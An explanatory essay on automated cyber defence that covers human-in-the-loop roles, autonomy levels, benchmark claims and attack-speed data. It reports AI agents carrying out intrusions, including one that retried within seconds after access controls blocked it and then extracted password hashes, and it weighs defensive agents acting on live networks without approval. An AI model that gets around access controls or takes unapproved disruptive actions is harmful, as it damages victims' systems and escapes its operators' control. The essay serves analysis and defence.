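# Will security become the management of AI systems, and can people keep control of automated cyber defence?

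## How does automated cyber defence work, and where do people stand in it?

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to take protective action on a computer network without a person carrying it out. The action may be small, such as deleting an infected email attachment, or large, such as cutting an office off from the internet. Larger organisations usually run such software from a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch the organisation's networks, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. For a long time the software carried out simple tasks quickly while people did the analysis. AI systems now do some of the analysis too, so it matters which parts of the work a machine does and what power people keep over it.

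Cyber defence follows a fairly settled order. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides the handling of an attack into detection, response and recovery.

### Files change their names at 3 a.m.

At 3 a.m. a company's file server starts renaming thousands of files a minute. The cause may be ransomware or an approved data migration, which look much alike in the first minute. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, and it often gives each file a new extension. If the cause is a migration, the IT department scheduled it for that hour because nobody would be working.

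A sensor on the server records each file rename, with the time, the account and the program responsible. These records may not be enough to identify the source. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers cases where an infected workstation encrypts files on a server. It tells responders to check the server's open files and sessions, and to capture network traffic until they find the address the renaming comes from.

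Three kinds of software could be involved. A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever one account renames more than 500 files in a minute, whether the cause is the migration or the attack. A playbook, a written or programmed sequence of steps for a given kind of incident, would start from that alert and collect the same records every time. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as search, code or network commands. It would also start from the alert, but would choose the next record to fetch based on what it found in the last one.

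The next step is triage, the first sorting of alerts into harmless, suspicious and malicious. The volume of alerts makes this difficult. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Many alerts are false positives, raised when a system mistakes harmless activity for an attack. The paper gives their share as up to 80% in one place and up to 99% in another, so both figures warrant caution.

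A fixed rule would give the renamed files a standard score of high severity, because many files were renamed on a file server. A playbook would check the calendar of approved changes, close the alert if a migration was listed for that server at that time, and otherwise wake the analyst on call. If the calendar listed the migration for the following night, the playbook would wake the analyst. An agent could instead look for signs that somebody had started the job a day early, as the analyst would.

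Investigation addresses the questions that triage leaves open. Under CISA's checklist, responders look for new administrator accounts, tampering with backups, and signs that someone is copying data out of the network with tools such as Rclone. An administrator might also use Rclone for a migration, so no single clue is conclusive. A fixed rule is of no further use at this stage. A playbook runs its listed searches and attaches the results. An agent could open a few of the renamed files to see whether they are still readable and then follow up on whatever it found, which a playbook could do only if its author had planned for it.

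### Containment and recovery

Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading. Several such actions are available for the server, and they differ in how much they affect and how easy they are to undo.

| Action | What it reaches | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the renaming program | One program | Restarting it, and perhaps sorting out a half-finished migration by hand |
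| Freeze the account | Everything that account does, on any machine | Unfreezing it and rerunning the jobs that failed |
| Isolate the server | One machine and everybody who depends on it | Reconnecting it |
| Take the network offline at the switch | A whole office or site | Reconnecting it and restarting services in the right order |
| Power the server down | One machine and everybody who depends on it | Switching it on again, though evidence held in memory is gone for good |

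The reach of a defensive action does not determine whether it can be reversed. An engineer can restore a whole network after cutting it off, but powering down even one server permanently destroys evidence, which is why CISA reserves that step for machines that responders cannot disconnect in any other way. Reversible actions can also cause lasting losses. Reconnecting a server takes a minute, but it does not recover the orders that customers failed to place while the server was offline. Waiting can cause permanent losses too, since files that ransomware encrypts while people decide what to do may be unrecoverable if no clean backup exists.

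NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security software contain some threats automatically, such as by quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that human responders be able to choose containment actions manually, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them. High-impact decisions, such as whether to shut down a critical service, may belong to the organisation's leadership.

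A fixed rule always responds to its trigger in the same way, for example by isolating a server when too many files are renamed. A playbook can branch, isolating an ordinary server at once but requiring a person's approval if the server is on a list of critical machines. An agent can choose among the actions or combine them, perhaps freezing one account and leaving the server running for everyone else. That choice involves weighing speed against how the attacker might react. CISA warns that intruders may be watching for signs of discovery, and that isolating machines without coordination can prompt them to spread ransomware widely before the network goes offline. A rule that cuts off the first infected machine within a second may therefore alert an attacker who already controls twenty others.

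Recovery depends on what the renaming turned out to be. If it was the migration, the company needs a rollback, which means undoing the containment to restore the previous state. Staff reconnect the server and let the job finish. If it was ransomware, staff restore files from backups, and NIST tells them to check the backups for signs of compromise before restoring and the restored systems afterwards. A fixed rule might do no more than lift a block after a set time. A playbook would check and restore systems in a listed order. An agent could work out which files the attack had affected and propose restoring only those, which is quicker than restoring everything but riskier if the agent has missed some.

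### Automation and autonomy

The rule and the playbook are examples of automation, while the agent may be autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes this distinction from robotics. Automation carries out tasks that somebody defined in advance, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons about what is uncertain and adapts its actions in situations its designers did not program it for. Even a playbook with four hundred branches is still automation, because it cannot adapt when none of them fits.

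Mayoral-Vilches sets out six levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 0 people work without any tools, which hardly ever happens. At Level 1 they use tools but make every decision, and at Level 2 a language model suggests a plan that they carry out. Level 3 systems complete whole sequences of steps in well-defined scenarios but need people for unusual cases. Level 4 systems attempt the entire job under human oversight. Level 5 systems would need no people in any conditions, and in mid-2025 Mayoral-Vilches knew of none. The levels were designed for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, so they fit defence only loosely.

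Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped a public leaderboard for reporting software flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. He argues that if a person can veto the machine at any point, that person is a working part of the system, so the system cannot be Level 5. He fears that buyers who believe the word "autonomous" will stop supervising the tool just where it needs supervision. His fear is reasonable, but he works for a company that develops a rival open-source framework, which he places at Level 4.

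The argument about vetoes is weaker because it conflates what a system can do with what its owners allow it to do. An agent that can handle a migration started on the wrong night can still do so after someone installs a stop button. It seems better to use "autonomy" for the ability and describe the permission separately.

The word "agent" doesn't settle how autonomous a product is, either. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, distinguishes reactive agents, which respond immediately to events, from deliberative ones, which plan and reason. Reactive agents are fast but may lack foresight, while deliberative ones often need more computing power and upkeep. A purely reactive agent watching the file server would behave much like the fixed rule. Terms shift even within one research group. Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025), in *CAI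 Fluency*, use "automation" for an AI system that carries out tasks on direct human instruction, and "agency" for one that people configure in advance to operate independently.

### Four kinds of work inside one system

A single level of automation also doesn't show which parts of the process are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree of automation can differ between functions in the same system.

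Suppose the company's sensors collect every record automatically and its software correlates and scores them, but an analyst decides what to do. When the analyst clicks "isolate", software carries out the order across the network. That defence is highly automated in gathering information and in acting, fairly automated in analysis and hardly automated in deciding. A basic antivirus program checks files on one computer against a list of known malware and deletes any match. Its analysis is crude, but it decides and acts with no person involved. Asking which of the two is "more automated" overall isn't useful, because the degree of automation differs from stage to stage.

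Defenders have tended to automate the early functions, such as detection, first. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research literature and found five times as many applications in detection as in response. It shows what this imbalance can mean with the example of HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable, which attackers released on the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Defence organisations, which had invested in AI-based detection for years, recognised the threat immediately, and engineers produced signatures for identifying it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

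Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging an automated system first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and only then by factors such as its reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They put people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who used to read a server's logs now reads a machine's summary of them and has to decide how much to trust it.

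### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for people's role in automated systems come largely from the debate over weapons. When a person is in the loop, the machine needs approval before each action. When a person is on the loop, they watch the machine, and it acts unless they stop it. When people are out of the loop, the machine acts and they learn of it afterwards, or never. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a similar division in a 1995 scheme by the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. At one level the human consents to the system's decision, at the next the human can only veto it, and under full automation the human does nothing.

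In the example of the renamed files, an in-the-loop system prepares to isolate the server and waits for the analyst's approval. If the analyst on call takes twenty minutes to wake up and log in, the renaming continues for those twenty minutes. An on-the-loop system alerts the analyst that it will isolate the server in sixty seconds, and does so unless the analyst objects. An out-of-the-loop system isolates the server at once, and the analyst finds out in the morning. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US military's use of AI, notes that "in the loop" generally conveys only a degree of direct human involvement. That is too vague for this example, where the important difference is whether the system waits for an answer before it acts.

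The middle position, with a human on the loop, is hard to define. In its 2012 report on armed robots, Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. The same is true of a cyber defence system that allows sixty seconds to veto an action at 3 a.m., when nobody is at the desk.

The three positions apply to individual actions rather than whole systems. A company could let its software stop a suspicious program without asking, give an analyst a minute to object before the software isolates a server, and require a manager's approval before anyone cuts off the network. This arrangement takes into account how much each action affects and how easily it can be undone, and engineers can formally specify it as limits on what a defensive system may do by itself.

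### From spam filters to AI agents

Spam filters and antivirus programs have long acted without human approval. People mostly accepted this because the actions were narrow and often easy to reverse. For example, a user can retrieve a message from the junk folder. Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems extended automatic blocking to network traffic.

Early security operations centres (SOCs) did more monitoring than responding. Mohsin and colleagues recount that these centres relied on software that pooled logs from many sources and matched them against rules and signatures of known attacks, while analysts sorted the results by hand. SOCs later added programmed playbooks and tools that monitor individual computers and can isolate them. Together these could block an address, disconnect a machine or revoke a user's access with minimal human input, but they coped poorly with attacks that their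 designers had not foreseen.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged a contest with no human players. Seven systems spent a day finding and patching flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, while probing their opponents for the same weaknesses. According to Computerworld, the contest ran to 96 rounds, and the teams watched from a cordoned-off area. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the programme's manager, Mike Walker, called the result "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. The winner then entered a tournament against human experts. DARPA (2016) published Walker's forecast with the audited results: "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

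The systems ran without any human involvement during that contest, but Lohn and colleagues judge them not particularly autonomous because they relied on techniques that humans had mostly prescribed. The contest also took place on a purpose-built testbed, where a bad patch could lose points but could not take a hospital offline.

Researchers then turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually inside a simulated network. Real networks proved hard to simulate. Even a network of ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings each, offers a thousand possible actions, about three times the number of opening moves in Go. In June 2023, Lohn and colleagues reported that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use, counting only agents that can take many kinds of action across a network.

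Large language models provided another way to automate cyber defence, because they can read logs and incident reports and work with security tools through ordinary language. Mohsin and colleagues adapted one to help analysts with detection, triage and response in a simulated security operations centre. Their framework sets how much such a system may do on its own for each task, based on the task's complexity, how critical the systems involved are and how much trust the decision requires.

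## Why do some expect security to become the management of AI systems?

Some researchers and security firms expect AI agents to do most of the work of cyber defence, while people decide what the agents may do and deal with whatever the agents can't handle. They differ in emphasis, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Attacks and alerts are growing faster than the number of people available to deal with them.
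2. Attacks move faster than people can decide how to respond.
3. AI systems can do the work about as well as people, and far more cheaply.
4. Machines will therefore take most defensive actions, while people set goals and limits and handle exceptions.

Claims 1 to 3 can be tested against evidence. Claim 4 predicts what organisations will do if the others are true, and it depends most on the claim about competence. If AI did the work badly, a flood of fast attacks would put defenders in trouble without giving them a reason to hand the work to AI. Volume and speed are separate reasons to automate, and either could be enough to justify automating part of the work. If attacks became rare but stayed fast, a company would still want a machine to isolate its file server at 3 a.m. If attacks slowed to a human pace while alerts kept multiplying, the company would want machines for triage but could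 leave containment to its staff. Even without either pressure, it might automate if the price were low enough.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that organisations will let capable software act on their networks. Some of the critics' most serious objections are to this premise.

### Too many attacks, too little time

The best official evidence on the volume of attacks is a CISA alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks are tools in which language-model agents carry out stages of an attack. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, though it gave no count. It warned that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try a wider variety of attack routes.

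The increase seems recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 professionals, 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. But Darktrace sells AI-based defence, and respondents' impressions are weak evidence of how common AI-driven attacks are, because victims often can't tell whether AI carried out an attack.

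Even a large rise in attacks wouldn't settle whether to rely on automation or hire more people. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quoted two company heads who drew opposite conclusions from the same official warnings. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security said that businesses could not counter autonomous attacks "by simply hiring more people". He asked the government to fund defensive automation and set standards for identity security, his company's business. John Strand, owner of the consultancy Black Hills Information Security, told organisations to "staff up now" and hoped they would hire recent college graduates. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, takes a middle position, arguing that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new AI tools but that the UK still needs a well-educated cyber workforce.

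Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a company that sells AI-based alerts, argued at a conference in June 2026 that human-in-the-loop processes are too slow for attackers' new timescales (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"*). His example was React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers exploited within hours, when a team without AI might have needed days just to compile a report on how to react. The example supports automating the investigation, but it doesn't show that software should isolate machines without human approval. Slowik himself expected humans to keep making the decisions with AI's help.

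### Can AI do the work?

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*. By "cybersecurity superintelligence" they mean AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all of the field's disciplines, under real-world constraints. They trace the way there through three systems that members of the group helped to build:

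- **PentestGPT (2023)** used a language model to plan a penetration test. A person typed the commands, checked the results and corrected the strategy.
- **CAI (2025)** runs the commands itself, and human oversight is optional.
- **G-CTR (2026)** adds game theory. It turns logs into a map of possible attack routes, calculates good strategies for attacker and defender, and feeds a summary back to the agent.

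They write that the human goes from actor to operator to supervisor over this sequence. A supervisor has to understand what the AI can and can't do and recognise when to step in, without following every move.

Their abstract has CAI working 3,600 times faster than humans at 1/156 of the cost. The speed figure holds only for particular tasks. Across all 54 challenges in their benchmark, CAI was 11 times faster, taking about 31 hours against nearly 15 days for people. The challenges come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems or decode data to find a hidden piece of text. Sorted by difficulty, the total times look like this:

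| Difficulty | CAI (hours) | People (hours) | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.3 | 236.9 | CAI |
| Easy | 7.4 | 7.2 | People, barely |
| Medium | 8.3 | 98.3 | CAI |
| Hard | 10.5 | 9.6 | People |
| Insane | 4.8 | 3.1 | People |

The very easy challenges account for two-thirds of all the human time. Without them, CAI's lead falls from 11-fold to a little under fourfold. On the easy, hard and insane challenges combined, people took about 20 hours and CAI about 23.

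People also took almost ten days on the easiest challenges but three hours on the hardest, which is odd. The levels may have held different numbers of challenges, or the clocks may have kept running while contestants slept or worked on something else. If the clocks did keep running, the cost comparison is also unreliable, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculated the cost of human labour by multiplying those hours by a rate of $48.54. For the AI, they counted only the $109 in model fees and left out the wages of anyone who sets up the agent and checks its work.

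Another of their figures implies a smaller saving. Running one agent continuously for a month on the best models costs about $5,940, which they consider unaffordable for most organisations. At their hourly rate, having one person on duty around the clock for that month would cost about $35,000, so the agent is roughly six times cheaper if it does as much work as the person. They also describe a way of switching between models that cuts the agent's cost by 98%, which would make the saving very large again.

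CAI did best at forensics and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). People were faster at cryptography and "pwn" (exploiting flaws in compiled programs). These results date from 2025 and probably understate what AI can do now. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay from April 2026, discusses an Anthropic model that finds flaws in operating systems and turns them into working exploits without expert guidance, which is close to the skill that pwn challenges test. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber operations AI can reliably complete alone doubles about every five months.

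The evidence for superhuman strategy is weaker. In 44 tests on practice networks, G-CTR raised an agent's success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%, so the agent still failed more than half the tests. In contests between attacking and defending agents, its best configuration beat agents without G-CTR two to one. These gains are useful, but the comparison was with other AI agents, so it can't show that the system reasons better than human experts.

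Fifteen of the paper's seventeen authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and licenses it partly on proprietary terms, yet they declare no competing interests. They concede that delegated decision-making "remains out of scope in real-world incident response". They also expect people to supervise AI systems, but worry that human intuition may be insufficient when those systems reason at superhuman speed.

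### The work that would remain for people

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to attackers, and they expect agents eventually to excel in all four. To show what AI can already do, they cite a DARPA contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing, and a criminal who used Anthropic's Claude to break into networks, choose what to steal and work out how much to demand for it.

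They then sketch how defence might adapt, in a sequence they call speculation. AI would make the specialists who hunt for software flaws more productive, and companies would turn the hunt into a routine operation called "VulnOps". Software makers would make finding and fixing flaws part of development, so that many patches would be in place before a product shipped. In the last phase, organisations would run agents that repair flaws they find in software they had bought, without waiting for the vendor. Adkins and colleagues call this a self-healing network, and point out that a customer's agent might write a bad patch for a vendor's product, which raises questions of liability. Most of this automation removes flaws before anyone exploits them, so a company could adopt all of it and still keep a person involved in decisions to isolate servers.

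Palo Alto Networks' *The End of the Human Analyst?* describes a new role in security operations centres, the "AI Team Leader". The company sells AI tools for these centres. The leader supplies knowledge of the business that the AI agents lack, sets their rules of engagement and approves high-stakes actions. Employers would judge leaders by how well their AI improves security instead of by how many tickets they close, and could expand their defences without hiring proportionally more staff.

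The company's example of the threat is an adversary directing a team of AI agents at 3 a.m., faster than humans can act, yet the company requires a human to authorise isolating a critical server. If attacks really do outrun human decisions, the defence will stall while it waits for that authorisation. If there is enough time for a human to decide, speed becomes a weaker reason for automating the rest of the defence.

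The British government has adopted much of the argument. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for AI agents that find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency reasons that attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance from weeks to minutes. According to Computer Weekly, it envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, not necessarily with human intervention.

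### Technical problems and political problems

One of the most forceful objections comes from inside the same agency. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins his September 2026 blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake. It holds that attackers face only technical problems, whereas "all defensive problems are political problems".

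An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. The answers are usually clear, because an exploit either runs or doesn't, and automated tools do well with that kind of feedback. Defence often has no clear state of success, as Martin recounts from Chismon's post. A night without alerts on a file server could mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is inside and unnoticed.

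Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses little when an exploit fails. Defenders act on live systems, where a patch can take down remote access for the whole staff and a new firewall rule can break part of the business. Because errors do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that to some board members, a botched defence that shuts down the company's IT would look much like a successful attack, except that they would have someone to complain to.

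The "political" problems are mostly mundane. Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, gives examples in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*: getting a budget to replace an ageing server, finding a time when the company can tolerate patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Heaton observes that AI products do not get change requests approved.

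Ellis (2026) had taken a bleaker view five months earlier in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*. He argues that an attacker who launches a thousand automated exploits succeeds even if 997 fail, whereas one bad change by a defender may stop the payroll, and one overly clever containment action may bring down a hospital. Nobody could let an agent rewrite a large company's firewall rules in real time, but an attacker could release the same agent into the company's network without asking anyone. Ellis also thinks that defensive AI is being sold for the wrong places. It helps with application code, sorting flaws and adding context to alerts, whereas state-backed intruders such as Salt Typhoon operate in forgotten routers and obsolete operating systems that nobody can fix with a code change.

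These objections point to a weakness in the evidence for competence. A capture-the-flag contest gives the clear signal that Chismon says defence lacks, since a player either has the hidden text or doesn't, and no business depends on the target. CAI's results therefore show little about whether an agent can tell an approved migration from ransomware and choose the least damaging response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment from their own group in which attackers had no statistical advantage once defenders used AI too, but that was also a contest, where defenders couldn't disconnect real customers and didn't have to answer to a board.

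But Chismon's claim that a human must weigh each action is too broad. Nobody weighs each decision of a spam filter, because its mistakes usually do little harm. Some defensive work also has a fairly clear test of success. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* proposes that defensive agents repeatedly try exploits against a real installation until they have confirmed both the flaw and the fix. A patch that stops the exploit and passes the company's tests has clearly done some good, although it may still break a function that the tests don't cover.

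Chismon does not reject automated defence either. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts, and says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. That rules out relying on such systems now but leaves open whether machines will eventually take most defensive actions, an outcome his own agency is working towards.

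### Fewer ways in

Other critics accept that attacks are fast but doubt that faster reaction is the best answer. In its alert, CISA stresses that the new attack tools use familiar techniques against familiar vulnerabilities. A November 2026 NCSC post by Chismon and two colleagues has a similar emphasis in its title, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CISA's advice therefore starts with reducing exposure. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, patch promptly, require logins that resist phishing, give each account as few permissions as possible, and divide networks so that an intruder can't move freely.

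Several of these measures limit the damage however fast the attacker moves. If the account that starts renaming files at 3 a.m. can write to only one department's folder, the other folders are safe from it whether the analyst wakes up in two minutes or twenty.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, calls his version of this approach "defensive minimalism". He argues, in Zorz (2026), *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to examine any organisation closely, including its old programming interfaces, forgotten subdomains and archived copies of its website, so obscurity no longer protects anyone. Detection isn't enough either, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline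 still takes an hour. Katmor would presumably want to automate that decision, but Roth would rather reduce what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities that people need for their jobs.

Vendors have an interest on this side of the argument too. Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells software for managing passwords and privileged access, told Zurier that "we cannot layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation and expect resilience" and recommended strict control of privileged access. That advice suits his company's business, but CISA gives the same advice.

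AI can also do much of the work of preventing attacks. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing flaws one at a time scales poorly, because a company that fixes a critical flaw learns nothing about the flaws that remain. Rohlf, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to map the code that is reachable in a given installation, so that the owner can remove or restrict whatever that installation doesn't need. This makes even undiscovered flaws harder to exploit. If the method works widely, a company that puts prevention ahead of reaction could still end up managing AI systems, with staff deciding which functions the business needs and agents removing the rest.

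Prevention also has limits. A hospital can't disconnect everything that outsiders might reach, and an intruder with a stolen password may look like a legitimate user. Some equipment can't be patched. The Mythos essay recommends keeping such equipment behind restrictive, constantly updated layers of protection, and predicts that defence will eventually gain the advantage, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. Removing old systems requires money and somebody's consent, so the political obstacles that slow automated defence also slow prevention. Ellis gives the example of a Windows XP machine that still runs at an airport because other software depends on it.

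### What the two sides disagree about

Almost nobody in this debate wants to remove people from security or to do without AI. One disagreement is over whether skill shown in contests carries over to live networks. More contest victories won't resolve this, but data from agents working on real systems would help, if it counted the outages they caused as well as the attacks they stopped.

The sides also differ over when a human has to decide. Chismon wants somebody to weigh each action. CISA tells organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has approved and tested beforehand. Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens, whom Zurier also quotes, drew the same lesson from Countershift, the FBI's programme for resisting these attacks. He said organisations should decide in advance who has the authority to act. In both cases a person still takes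 the action, but the organisation settles whether it is acceptable before the emergency. A company could also give software advance approval for actions the company can foresee. But an autonomous agent may choose an action that nobody has thought of, which is much harder to approve in advance.

Whether an organisation should spend money next on faster reaction depends on how many attacks would still get through after it had fixed its basic weaknesses, and on how much damage they would do before a person could respond. The answer will vary with the organisation. Eichenbaum notes that a rural hospital or a water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Without software that acts on its own, nobody may respond to an overnight attack until morning. But these organisations also have the fewest people to set the software's limits and to repair the damage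 when it disconnects the wrong machine.

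## Are attacks now too fast for human decisions?

A human decision can prevent harm only if it comes in time. Counting from the moment an attacker first gets in, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

The time people have to decide on a response is the time an attack takes to cause harm, minus the time needed to detect it and carry out the response. If an intruder needs thirty minutes to reach the backups, and software takes five minutes to detect the intruder and one minute to isolate a computer, people have twenty-four minutes to decide.

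Analysts may spend much of that time on things other than thinking. The analyst on call for the file server needed twenty minutes to wake up and log in. Analysts may also be busy with something else. If six intrusions start at once and one analyst needs ten minutes to decide on each, the sixth decision comes after an hour, fifty minutes of which is waiting.

The other side of the condition is less exact because someone has to define serious harm. For a research laboratory it might be the first stolen document, and for a hospital the loss of its backups. Sometimes harm builds up steadily, with no single deadline. Ransomware that encrypts 3,000 files a minute will encrypt 60,000 in the 20 minutes it takes an analyst to log in, but a decision at that point still saves the remaining files.

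### An intruder spreading inside a network

The best-known measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018 and calculates it from intrusions it observes. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average presumably excludes intruders who were stopped on the first computer.

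*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives earlier average breakout times of 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report. The company used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in sixty. That was fast enough when breakout took almost two hours, but not when it took 48 minutes. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

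Breakout is a cautious deadline, since reaching a second computer does not in itself cause serious harm. Other measurements run until the attacker has stolen data or completed the attack, and Columbus reports two of them. In the fastest cases handled by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigators, attackers began taking data out 72 minutes after getting in. In July 2026 an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders, in 12 minutes 42 seconds. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) examines a slower case from Unit 42, in which AI agents carried out every step of an intrusion in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that people would have needed about two weeks.

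The table shows how much time people would have to decide in each case if the defence took one minute to detect the intruder and one more to isolate a computer.

| What the attacker did | Time taken | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | Nothing |
| Started stealing data, in one 2025 intrusion (CrowdStrike) | Under 4 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| AI agent completed an attack on a decoy (Columbus) | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Under 11 minutes |
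| Average breakout by criminal groups (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Fastest data thefts that Unit 42 investigated (Columbus) | 72 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Intrusion run by AI agents (Cornelißen) | Under 10 hours | Several hours |

An analyst who needs twenty minutes to reach a keyboard is too late in the first three cases. In the average breakout, the same analyst has seven minutes to review the evidence and decide. A company with an analyst already at the desk could handle most of these cases, but not the two fastest, if it does detect intruders within a minute.

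CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, went further at the company's conference in September. "There's no gap left to measure," he said, and CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure. But an average of 29 minutes is still a gap, and CrowdStrike sells software that responds automatically. His claim is more plausible as a forecast. By October, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half. Some of that increase may come from CrowdStrike looking harder for automated intrusions. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), the company's annual threat-hunting report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard until this year's edition, which added automated ones.

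Defenders also have to make decisions more often when the attacker is an AI agent. Meyers estimates that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In a campaign that compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, access controls blocked an agent's first attempt to get into the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. The agent was trying another way in 29 seconds later, and 17 minutes after that it had extracted five password hashes, the scrambled forms in which computers store passwords. A person approving each block would have had to approve a second within half a minute, and might have faced several more before the agent stopped.

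*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that when one criminal group passed its access to another in 2025, the median delay after the break-in was 22 seconds, compared with over eight hours three years earlier. The figure comes from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, where Kutscher works. The fall reflects a change in how criminals cooperate. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so no sale has to take place in between. The figure doesn't show whether attacks are too fast for human decisions, because the second group may still wait before acting. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second group began working by hand about 70 minutes after the infection, and later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. A defender who took the first,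 minor-looking alert seriously would have had an hour to respond.

### Nineteen minutes to detect, nineteen hours to respond

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit, published the timings of an attack on its systems. On September 21, 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, its support-ticket software. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent gained full control of the system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services.

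DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. The team then took 19 hours to mount a first response, during which it drew up a containment plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Getting to the first response took about two-thirds of the roughly 28 hours. Detection took only about 1%, so better detection would have saved almost no time. Quicker thinking alone would not have been enough either, because the volunteers had to assemble in person as part of the containment.

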